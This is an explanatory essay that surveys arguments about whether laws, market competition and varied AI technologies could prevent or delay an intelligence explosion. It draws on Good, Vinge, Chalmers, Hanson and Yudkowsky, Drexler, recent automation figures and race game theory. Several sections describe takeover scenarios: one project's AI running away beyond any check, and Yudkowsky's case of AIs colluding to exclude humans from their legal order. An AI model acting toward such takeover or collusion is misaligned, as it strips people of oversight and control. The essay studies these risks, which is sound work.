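# Can regulation, market competition and diversity of AI technologies prevent or delay the singularity?

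## What preventing or delaying the singularity would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. The most discussed route is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do more research. Some people expect competition between companies, laws and the variety of AI technologies to keep this loop under control. Others expect competition to speed it up, and disagree among themselves about whether law can restrain it. Part of the dispute arises because people use "prevent" to mean several different results.

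### Four definitions

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not want to prevent it, and he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early (quoted on organism.earth).

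In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge emphasized what people could no longer do after the singularity, which he described as the point at which our existing models of the world stop working. He argued that once intelligence greater than ours drives progress, it will create even more intelligent entities even faster, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

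In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses in which people used the word. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, which known physics rules out. Chalmers took the core sense to be I. J. Good's, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

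*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that the paper's proposals would bind. Defining the explosion by pace suits the question of delay better than defining it by level of intelligence, because laws and markets can plausibly change the pace. However, Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to tell exactly when an explosion is under way.

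### The loop, and how far it has closed

Chan and colleagues worry most about a feedback loop that runs through software alone. AI systems write code, run experiments and propose ideas, which leads to a more capable or cheaper system. The company can put that system to work on research almost at once, expanding its research workforce without hiring anyone, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction before anyone benefits. This kind of feedback is not new, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but people would do a smaller share of the work than before.

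Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has the computing power, or compute, to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands whom the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Discoveries would not rise in proportion to the number of workers, because many would duplicate each other's efforts or wait for compute. The returns to research effort determine whether fully automated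 research would accelerate with each turn of the loop, hold steady or fade.

AI developers' self-reported figures show that AI has taken over more of their engineering than of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its overall research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the same number, using Anthropic's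 word "leads". OpenAI and Google describe their use of AI without giving percentages. Google, for instance, reports using AI "to different degrees" in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. People still choose most of the problems, and Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" about a system that builds its own successor unaided.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and adds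 that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of that came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. The result is weaker because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Even at face value, a doubling means that a year's progress takes six months, which is well short of fitting years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

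### Three outcomes that "prevention" can mean

The claim that regulation or competition will prevent the singularity may mean that no intelligence explosion will ever happen. This is a very strong claim, because it requires either that AI self-improvement stall on its own or that a barrier hold in every country for as long as people build computers. Anthropic describes a scenario in which self-improvement stalls because more data and compute don't produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. The company thinks this is unlikely, though it also has commercial reasons to think so. If a new idea later overcame the obstacle, the stall would only have delayed the explosion.

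Delaying the explosion is a more modest goal than preventing it, and could mean starting it later or slowing it down. A five-year ban on automated AI research would postpone the start but might not change the speed afterwards. A limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period would stretch the process out. Either would provide more time, which would help most where defences depend on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one.

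Delay also has to be measured against what would otherwise have happened, not against a forecast. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and no one attributes the failure of that forecast to regulation. Chalmers's argument allows for ordinary delays, since by "soon after" he means within decades and by "before long" he means within centuries. A ten-year pause would not undermine his conclusion, but it could matter enormously to a government trying to prepare.

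The remaining possibility is that the explosion occurs as an *economy-wide acceleration*, in which many firms and countries progress very fast and none is far ahead. In a *single runaway*, by contrast, one project's self-accelerating AI gets so far ahead that no rival or government can check it. Much of the optimism about competition and diversity concerns the single runaway.

An intelligence explosion could happen even if no single project runs away from the others. Suppose that ten equally strong companies automate their research in the same month, and that each then makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten at today's pace. They copy each other so quickly that none is ever more than a week ahead. All ten have still been through an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, and everyone else has had one year to absorb ten years of change. But if research never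 accelerates itself, no project can run away by that route.

None of the four definitions requires a single dominant system. Vinge listed large computer networks, together with their users, among the things that might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a related argument by the engineer Eric Drexler that a research process could become superhumanly intelligent as tools took over more of it, without any single agent in charge.

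Spreading the explosion across more actors would still remove some of the danger. Chan and colleagues name three main risks: capabilities outpace society's ability to adapt, people lose oversight of the systems, and checks on power erode. Only the last depends mainly on one actor being far ahead of the others, and they accept that the diffusion of technology could help there. The other two result from the speed of progress. There is also no sharp line between an explosion shared by many actors and one dominated by a single actor, because at ten times today's pace a five-week lead is worth about a year of present progress, so a gap that matters little now could be decisive.

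### What could stop it: Chalmers's defeaters

In Chalmers's argument for a singularity, human-level AI is followed by AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and then by AI++, which is as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He kept the definition narrow because, if a defeater were simply anything that prevents a singularity, the claim "there will be a singularity, absent defeaters" would be nearly trivial.

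Defeaters apply when the capacity to build better minds exists but nobody uses it. This distinguishes them from two other kinds of obstacle he discusses. The capacity might run into limits or diminishing returns, which he calls a structural obstacle. Or it might grow without improving the abilities people care about, such as doing science or waging war, which he calls a correlation obstacle.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or other disaster, or a shortage of energy, money or other resources. Others are motivational. Chalmers thought these were the most likely, though he found it far from obvious that any would occur.

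- *Disinclination.* As the event draws closer, most people might not want to create such systems. The systems themselves might not want successors, either because their designers made them so or because they judge that successors would not serve their interests. Anthropic now entertains a similar possibility, that its models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve the problem of keeping their successors safe.
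- *Active prevention.* Someone might block development by "legal, financial, and military means". Chalmers doubted that this could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try, since stopping would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first.

A believer in the singularity can argue that it takes only one AI+ that greatly values creating greater ones. Chalmers granted that this may well be right if that system comes first, but said that otherwise other AI+ systems may be able to control it and block the path to a singularity. His reply is an early form of the argument from diversity. It assumes that the other systems are not all eager to build successors, because systems that were would have no reason to block the path.

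### Where regulation, competition and diversity act

Regulation is active prevention by legal means. A government can forbid a step in the loop, attach conditions to it, or restrict the compute that every step consumes. Restricting compute creates a resource limit, which is one of Chalmers's situational defeaters. Chan and colleagues suggest making continued development conditional on adequate safety measures, limiting how far capabilities may rise within a period, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Rules could also hold the loop to human speed. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck as its engineers merge more of it, so a legal duty to keep human reviewers would preserve a delay that companies otherwise have a strong reason to remove. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly crafted powers could let a government slow research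 everywhere except at a favoured company, which would delay the field while making a single runaway more likely.

Competition is harder to count as a defeater, because its most direct effect is to motivate developers, whereas a defeater would be a lack of motivation. Chalmers expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints, and Vinge thought each advance gave such a compelling advantage that a ban would only let someone else gain it. Competition could slow the loop only indirectly, for instance if rivals copied each other so fast that expensive research stopped paying for itself. That depends on how ideas spread, which competition also governs. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk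 giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. Such secrecy may slow the field as a whole, but it may also extend the leader's advantage.

A diversity of AI technologies, with many separate projects using different methods, makes it more likely that a dangerous system would face capable rivals, which is the check Chalmers had in mind. It also makes it more likely that at least one project succeeds, since a dead end for one method need not stop the others. Vinge saw several routes to the singularity, through computers, networks, human–machine interfaces and biology, and this variety was one of his reasons for confidence that it would occur.

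## The case that dispersed markets, institutions and technologies make a single runaway improbable

Several writers argue that AI research is too widely dispersed for one project to leave everyone else behind. None of them makes the whole argument, and they disagree about much else, but their claims fit together roughly as follows.

1. A single runaway requires one project to improve its AI faster than its rivals can follow, and to keep doing so until the lead amounts to control.
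2. AI improves mainly through a large number of small advances, which many developers, suppliers and users contribute.
3. Those advances spread. Firms sell them, copy them and build to common standards, so a lead starts to shrink soon after it opens.
4. Turning a better AI into power takes hardware, data, customers and the cooperation of organisations, and a project can't produce these by rewriting its own software.
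5. Therefore a single runaway is improbable.

The argument is that a single runaway is improbable, not impossible, and it weakens if some advances are very large or spread slowly. It also gives no limit on how fast all the projects together might advance.

### Many small innovations

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

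Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It keeps its improvements to itself and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

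One failed team is a small sample, but Hanson also relied on research into innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and on the three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were shared more evenly each time, which he thought was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. He called this evidence useful but weak, which seems right because the trend has only three data points.

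To apply this to AI, Hanson distinguished a system's content (its many small, modular features) from its architecture (the few features on which everything else depends). If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers use shared standards to exchange it, one project can't easily get far ahead. A runaway would need a dense series of architectural insights, each making the next easier to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but Hanson thought even that was not nearly enough for a runaway.

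Yudkowsky replied that modest changes in design can have enormous effects, since the human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, yet humans are far more powerful. Hanson attributed that power to culture, which let humans accumulate insights. Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs with different architectures could trade what they had learned, because two systems that each form a concept of an apple would in effect store it in different languages. Hanson answered that commercial developers have strong reasons to converge on compatible designs, even though visionaries choose incompatible ones.

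Later events have gone partly against both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he admired Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Language models have since become very capable using raw text and a fairly simple architecture. But that text holds much of the human heritage that Hanson said AI would need to inherit, and most developers settled on the same basic architecture, the transformer, as his view of standards would suggest. AIs also share what they learn more easily than Yudkowsky expected. A developer can train one model on another's outputs (distillation), or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public.

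Hanson gave less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In the version they argued about most, the AI starts out small and unnoticed and makes this change in a few weeks. Hanson's estimate therefore doesn't cover a frontier developer that already has enormous computing power and pulls away over a year. AI Impacts, a research group that summarised a conversation with Hanson, reports that examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

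### When the leader's margin grows

Hanson also listed the features of an industry that determine how far the best competitor outperforms the rest. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. The items below are the most relevant to law, competition and diversity.

| Narrows the leader's margin | Widens it |
|---|---|
| More competitors (the best beats the second best by less) | Large differences in resources |
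| Leaks of information about rivals' work | Earlier wins that make the next win easier |
| Shared standards | Quality that depends on a few crucial design choices |
| Firms that need inputs from one another | Legal barriers to sharing standards, information or inputs |
| Antitrust action | Competitors with very different designs |

Antitrust law can stop a few firms from becoming too dominant, but rules that stop competitors from sharing information protect whoever is ahead, even if legislators wrote them for another purpose.

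The entry about different designs, which Yudkowsky contributed, complicates the hope that competition and diversity work together. He reasoned that competitors with different designs will differ more in performance and find it harder to use common standards. Copying, the mechanism Hanson trusted most, works best when everyone builds similar systems. Very different AI technologies provide more independent chances of producing a rival to the leader, but also more chances of producing a leader that nobody knows how to copy. The argument for dispersion is therefore strongest when there are many firms with fairly similar technology.

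### Self-improvement without a single agent

Hanson wrote about dispersion between firms, but the engineer Eric Drexler located it in the research process. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that AI technology would improve itself recursively "in distributed systems". He contrasted this with the older picture of one opaque agent rewriting itself.

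In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler reasoned that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, and that AI automates tasks. He concluded that AI would automate the work that produces AI, and so the technology would improve itself. One system might write code while a second tests it and a third proposes experiments, and none of them needs a goal beyond its own task. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, a pool of services broad enough to cover any task, including developing new services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he predicted that developers would "pounce" on each advance in learning techniques and fold it into a growing range of services, so general capability would arrive piecemeal.

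Drexler's best argument against a runaway agent is that an AI that could strongly modify itself would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level services, where this ability would no longer give it much advantage. In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, the agent is dangerous because nothing comparable exists when it arrives.

However, Drexler's argument is mainly about how the software is organised rather than who owns it. His description would fit a thousand suppliers trading services with each other, or one company running every service in its own data centres. Anthropic's research, in which people and many instances of Claude divide the tasks, already looks something like the second case. Spreading work across systems makes a runaway agent less likely, but it protects against a runaway company only if rivals can get services of similar quality.

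Drexler did not expect dispersed improvement to be slow. The report's first chapter is titled "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion". He also warned that these services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors.

### Resources a project must get from outside

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to show that software can't improve itself very far alone. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is probably the best-known argument for a single runaway. Bostrom modelled the growth of a system's intelligence as

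$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is optimization power (the effort going into improvement) and $R$ is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A system that works on itself adds to $O$ as it gets more intelligent. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall asked what would happen if $R$ rose in step with intelligence too, for instance because the easy discoveries come first. The rate of growth then levels off at a constant, and there is no explosion.

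To find out whether recalcitrance would really rise, Benthall looked at prediction, which he took to be part of any intelligent task. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence could improve in four ways:

- *Accuracy.* It could calculate its updates more exactly, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- *Speed.* It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
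- *Prior beliefs.* It could start from better assumptions, but without new data it has no intelligent way of choosing them.
- *Data.* It could learn from better data, which it has to get by interacting with the world.

To keep improving, a system would therefore need faster hardware and better data from outside. Benthall expected many systems to compete for these resources, with no single agent in control. He concluded that regulators of computing hardware and data storage might matter more than the people who design algorithms.

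Benthall said his argument wasn't decisive. It shows that purely algorithmic improvement has a ceiling, but not how far below it present systems are, and the gap could be very large. A large laboratory can also produce much of the data that matters for AI research by running experiments on computers. Scarce resources don't guarantee many competitors either, since one company might buy most of the hardware.

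Even a project with a lead needs time to use it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, that the United States first tested a bomb in July 1945, and that the bomb did not give it control of the world. Wu adds that a rival only needs to counteract the leader, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate. Wu doesn't test that generalisation, and in the nuclear example every state's scientists worked at human speed. A project whose research ran ten times faster than its rivals' could do seven years of work in a little over eight months. Only delays that AI could not shorten, such as the time needed to build factories, would then protect the rivals.

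### Many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of a single leader because he thought intelligence could not be ranked on one scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that engineers always have to trade one off against another. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it more intelligent overall. Kelly therefore expected many kinds of specialised minds, a "Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".

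Kelly's claim that a general-purpose system can't outperform specialised ones has held up poorly, because general language models now outperform specialised software on many language tasks. His essay also lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might exist, including one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs only one such mind, however many other kinds exist.

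Kelly's criticism of what he called "thinkism" seems stronger. Nobody will cure cancer or build a working fusion reactor just by thinking about existing results, because both require many physical experiments. This is a good reason to expect AI to transform medicine more slowly than software. It applies less to AI research, where most experiments are computations.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in March 2026 that intelligence has always been plural, and that the next intelligence explosion would resemble a growing city more than a single mind. Their dispute, like Drexler's, is over the form an explosion would take.

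### What researchers expected

For *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton or Will There Be Many AGI Agents?*, the market-research company Emerj asked 32 AI researchers with PhDs whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed. About 58% expected fragmentation, 21% expected unity, and 21% answered neither or both. The reason they gave most often was competition, including intellectual property, rivalry in the same markets and geopolitics. Hanson, one of the respondents, said that civilisation would not learn to coordinate fast enough for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale.

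The survey's percentages fit a sample of 24 answers (14, 5 and 5), not 32, so the 17% who cited competition would be four people. The survey is undated, but Emerj discusses the 5G rollout as a current dispute, so the answers probably predate ChatGPT.

The question also used "united" both for AIs that merge because they benefit from cooperating and for one AI that defeats the others. None of the respondents who expected intelligence to increase gradually expected a united AI, and Emerj thought that the front-runner in an intelligence explosion would probably be well ahead. If people expect fragmentation because they expect gradual progress, their answers provide little evidence about whether AI would stay fragmented during rapid progress.

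### Very fast growth with nobody in front

Hanson doubted that any project would pull far ahead of the rest, but he took extremely fast growth seriously. He wrote that historical trends suggest watching for a transition to world growth "two or three orders of magnitude faster", which would take several years and happen at some point in the next century. Elsewhere in the debate he guessed that the economy would then double every week to month, and even monthly doubling would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year.

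That would be an extraordinary acceleration of the whole economy, and it is hard to see how people could foresee or steer it. Hanson thought digital copies of human brains were a more likely cause than hand-coded AI, but he also said that the AI sector as a whole "might grow very quickly" without one project pulling far ahead. His reasons for doubting a single runaway are compatible with a singularity, and he probably didn't mean them as an argument against one.

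Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't get far ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group won't get far ahead of humans. He expected such AIs to easily agree among themselves to exclude slow and defenceless humans from their legal system. Hanson disagreed, arguing that AIs with different goals would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace with each other, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions.

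Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether AIs could replace inherited law with something that works better for them. Yudkowsky thought they could, partly because an AI could inspect the source code of its advisers and monitor all its investments at once. Hanson thought most economists would side with him about how selfish agents cooperate. Neither had evidence from AIs. Even if Hanson is right, his institutions would protect people during very fast growth but might not slow it.

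Hanson suggested that institutions could slow development by requiring AI developers to show that they could pay for plausible harm, perhaps by taking out insurance. Insurers who feared large claims would test for dangerous scenarios and slow development if needed. This could restrain every insured developer, not only the leader. But it depends on a law that makes developers liable and on insurers who can estimate the risk. It also works poorly for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

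### Slow organisations and fast laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further than Hanson, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the change as a whole would be gradual. They distinguished between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption. A new method can appear suddenly, but hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from it, and safety rules slow them further where mistakes are dangerous. They compared AI with electric motors, which factory owners took decades to benefit from fully because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

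The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked in 2012 whether corporations might resist more actively. A public company aims to increase the value of its shares, and a singularity that did away with scarcity or money would be unlikely to serve that aim. Companies might therefore prefer a future in which shares still had value. But they decide one product at a time, and each better model raises a company's value, while a company that stopped improving its models would lose profits to a competitor. To resist, companies would have to recognise the dangerous step in advance and trust each other not to take it.

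A more serious gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an AI laboratory can use a new system in its own research without first persuading a sceptical outside institution, such as a hospital board. Adoption could therefore take forty years in the rest of the economy while a few companies rapidly used AI to improve AI software.

They anticipated this objection. They allowed that AI might speed up AI research without any obvious bound. But they pointed out that developers already relied heavily on AI, and thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to reach a sudden moment when self-improvement begins. They also doubted that more research output means proportionally more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones. Neural networks, for example, spent decades out of favour.

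The reply is an argument against a sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion defined by its pace, because automation can increase in small steps and still increase very fast. During 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with little supervision rose steeply without any single dramatic moment. AI systems doing research, trained on the same papers, might also worsen the crowding problem by pursuing the same popular ideas, or ease it by trying, with little effort, the ideas that people had dropped.

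Slow adoption could still limit the laboratories' funding. Frontier developers pay for computing power with sales revenue and investment, and investors may stop funding them if customers take too long to find profitable uses. That would restrain every developer that depends on investment, including the leader. This restraint would fail if investors were willing to wait until AI research was mostly automated, or if a government paid instead.

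## The case that competition makes the singularity impossible to stop

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought a ban would only let someone else gain the economic, military and "even artistic" advantages of automation.

He applied the same reasoning to safety rules. He thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competitors would choose the more dangerous version. If he was right, competition undermines safety rules as well as bans.

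Vinge accepted that the singularity might be technically impossible, for instance if the brain's neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. He also thought people had some freedom to set the conditions in which it begins. A ban that lets a slower developer take the lead would still delay the singularity somewhat, but Vinge didn't discuss by how much.

### Joy's proposal and the replies

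In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He feared these technologies mainly because their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy agreed with much of Vinge's diagnosis. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because arms races are very hard to end once they begin. He was hopeful because the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He said the country had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them, so it was safer not to make them.

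This reasoning applies to AI to the extent that rivals can copy or steal models. But unlike biological weapons, which have no commercial customers, a better AI model starts earning money immediately. Joy recognised this problem. He thought verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that companies would resist inspections that threatened their secrets. He still called verification a difficult problem, "but not an unsolvable one".

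The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But in *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology has no central effort to cancel, because it results from a general trend towards smaller devices that many separate projects pursue. Abandoning technological progress, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the least responsible people, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

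Kurzweil's fellow futurist Max More objected more strongly to enforcement. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

These objections are weaker against narrow bans, and Kurzweil supported some. He approved of a proposed guideline against building machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment, and he wanted regulators to oversee the rest. A comparable rule for AI might forbid developers from letting AI systems train their successors without human approval. His warning about underground work also applies less to frontier AI, which needs very large data centres, than to a small biology laboratory. But he still thought competition was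 a problem for broader limits. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he said he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause partly because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind those who didn't.

### Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists would call this problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when a race to AGI takes this form. AGI is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The report models two countries, but the same logic applies to two companies.

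Each developer chooses between holding back and speeding up at the expense of safety, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, it wins three times out of four. Speeding up also makes AGI more dangerous, which lowers both developers' payoffs by 1 even if only one of them speeds up. The average payoffs are as follows, with Developer 1's first.

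| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer 1 speeds up | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Developer 2 holds back, Developer 1 gets 7 by speeding up and only 6 by holding back. If Developer 2 speeds up, Developer 1 gets 5 by speeding up too and only 3 by holding back. Developer 2 faces the same choice, so both speed up and get 5 each, though each would have got 6 if both had held back.

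In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

where $A$ is the payoff for coming first, $B$ is the payoff for coming second, $x$ is the chance that a developer who holds back beats one who speeds up, and $c$ is the shared harm. The left-hand side is what a developer gains on average by speeding up. In the example it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than the harm of 1.

This result depends on first place being worth much more than second. If second place were worth 8 instead of 2, a developer would gain only 0.5 by speeding up, and would hold back as long as it expected its rival to do the same.

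The argument also assumes that developers cannot verify each other's restraint and punish a breach. Verification alone would not be enough, because a developer whose rival holds back still does best by speeding up. Abraham and colleagues note that the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation when players meet repeatedly. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a developer that wins quickly may never be punished.

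Finally, the harm has to fall on everyone. A developer whose rival is racing suffers the harm anyway, so it gains nothing by being careful. Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates as much danger as two, but acknowledge this may be wrong. In the example, if a second racer added more than 2 to the harm, a developer would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

The model can't be used to estimate how much restraint would delay AGI. It assumes that someone is certain to develop AGI, so mutual restraint makes AGI safer but doesn't prevent it. In the model, speeding up affects who wins and how dangerous the result is, but not when AGI arrives.

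### Evasion abroad and protection at home

Libertarians also distrust the people who would write the rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a global licensing framework for AI. Thomas Knapp responded in The Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won’t Stop the Singularity* that some governments would openly ignore such a framework, others would secretly evade it, and the most successful evaders would get the benefits of AI first. At home, he argued, regulation would mainly protect companies like OpenAI from competition, because the regulators would be experts "on their way to or from lucrative jobs" in the industry.

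The two halves of this argument are partly inconsistent. If licensing can keep small companies out of the market, governments can stop at least some people from developing AI. Knapp mainly worries that governments wouldn't stop the largest companies, which matter most for an intelligence explosion. That is a serious objection to letting the industry design its own licences, but it doesn't show that every rule would fail.

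Knapp also claimed that if a singularity is going to happen, it will happen whatever anyone does. His reason was that our ancestors have been improving their tools for at least 3.3 million years. That is good evidence that people will keep inventing things, but it doesn't show whether they could have delayed a particular invention by ten years.

### A ban in one country and a rule for everyone

Vinge's argument works well against a ban that leaves some capable developers free, because they can carry on. It doesn't show that a rule enforced on all of them would fail, because enforcement changes the payoffs. In the example above, a developer will hold back whatever its rival does if the expected penalty for speeding up is more than 2. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty itself has to be more than 8, which is nearly as much as winning is worth. Inspectors also have to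 catch the offender before it wins, because a developer with a decisive lead may be too powerful to punish.

More was thinking of every company, government and hidden group in a world of six billion people, and he would presumably reply that nobody could police them all. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model superintelligence as a contest between only two states, on the grounds that few others have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. A small number of developers would be much easier to monitor, although a powerful state can refuse inspectors in a way that a company can't.

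### When the danger outweighs the prize

Suppose the shared harm in the example is 3 instead of 1. If both developers hold back, each still gets 6, but one that speeds up alone now gets only 5, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. If one expects the other to race, however, it will race too, because it gets 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

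Several authors think a stag hunt describes the AI race better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the United States and China would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence if building it carried a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or disruption of their own political systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also ends by comparing the race to a stag hunt, and suggests that deterrence could give cooperation time to work.

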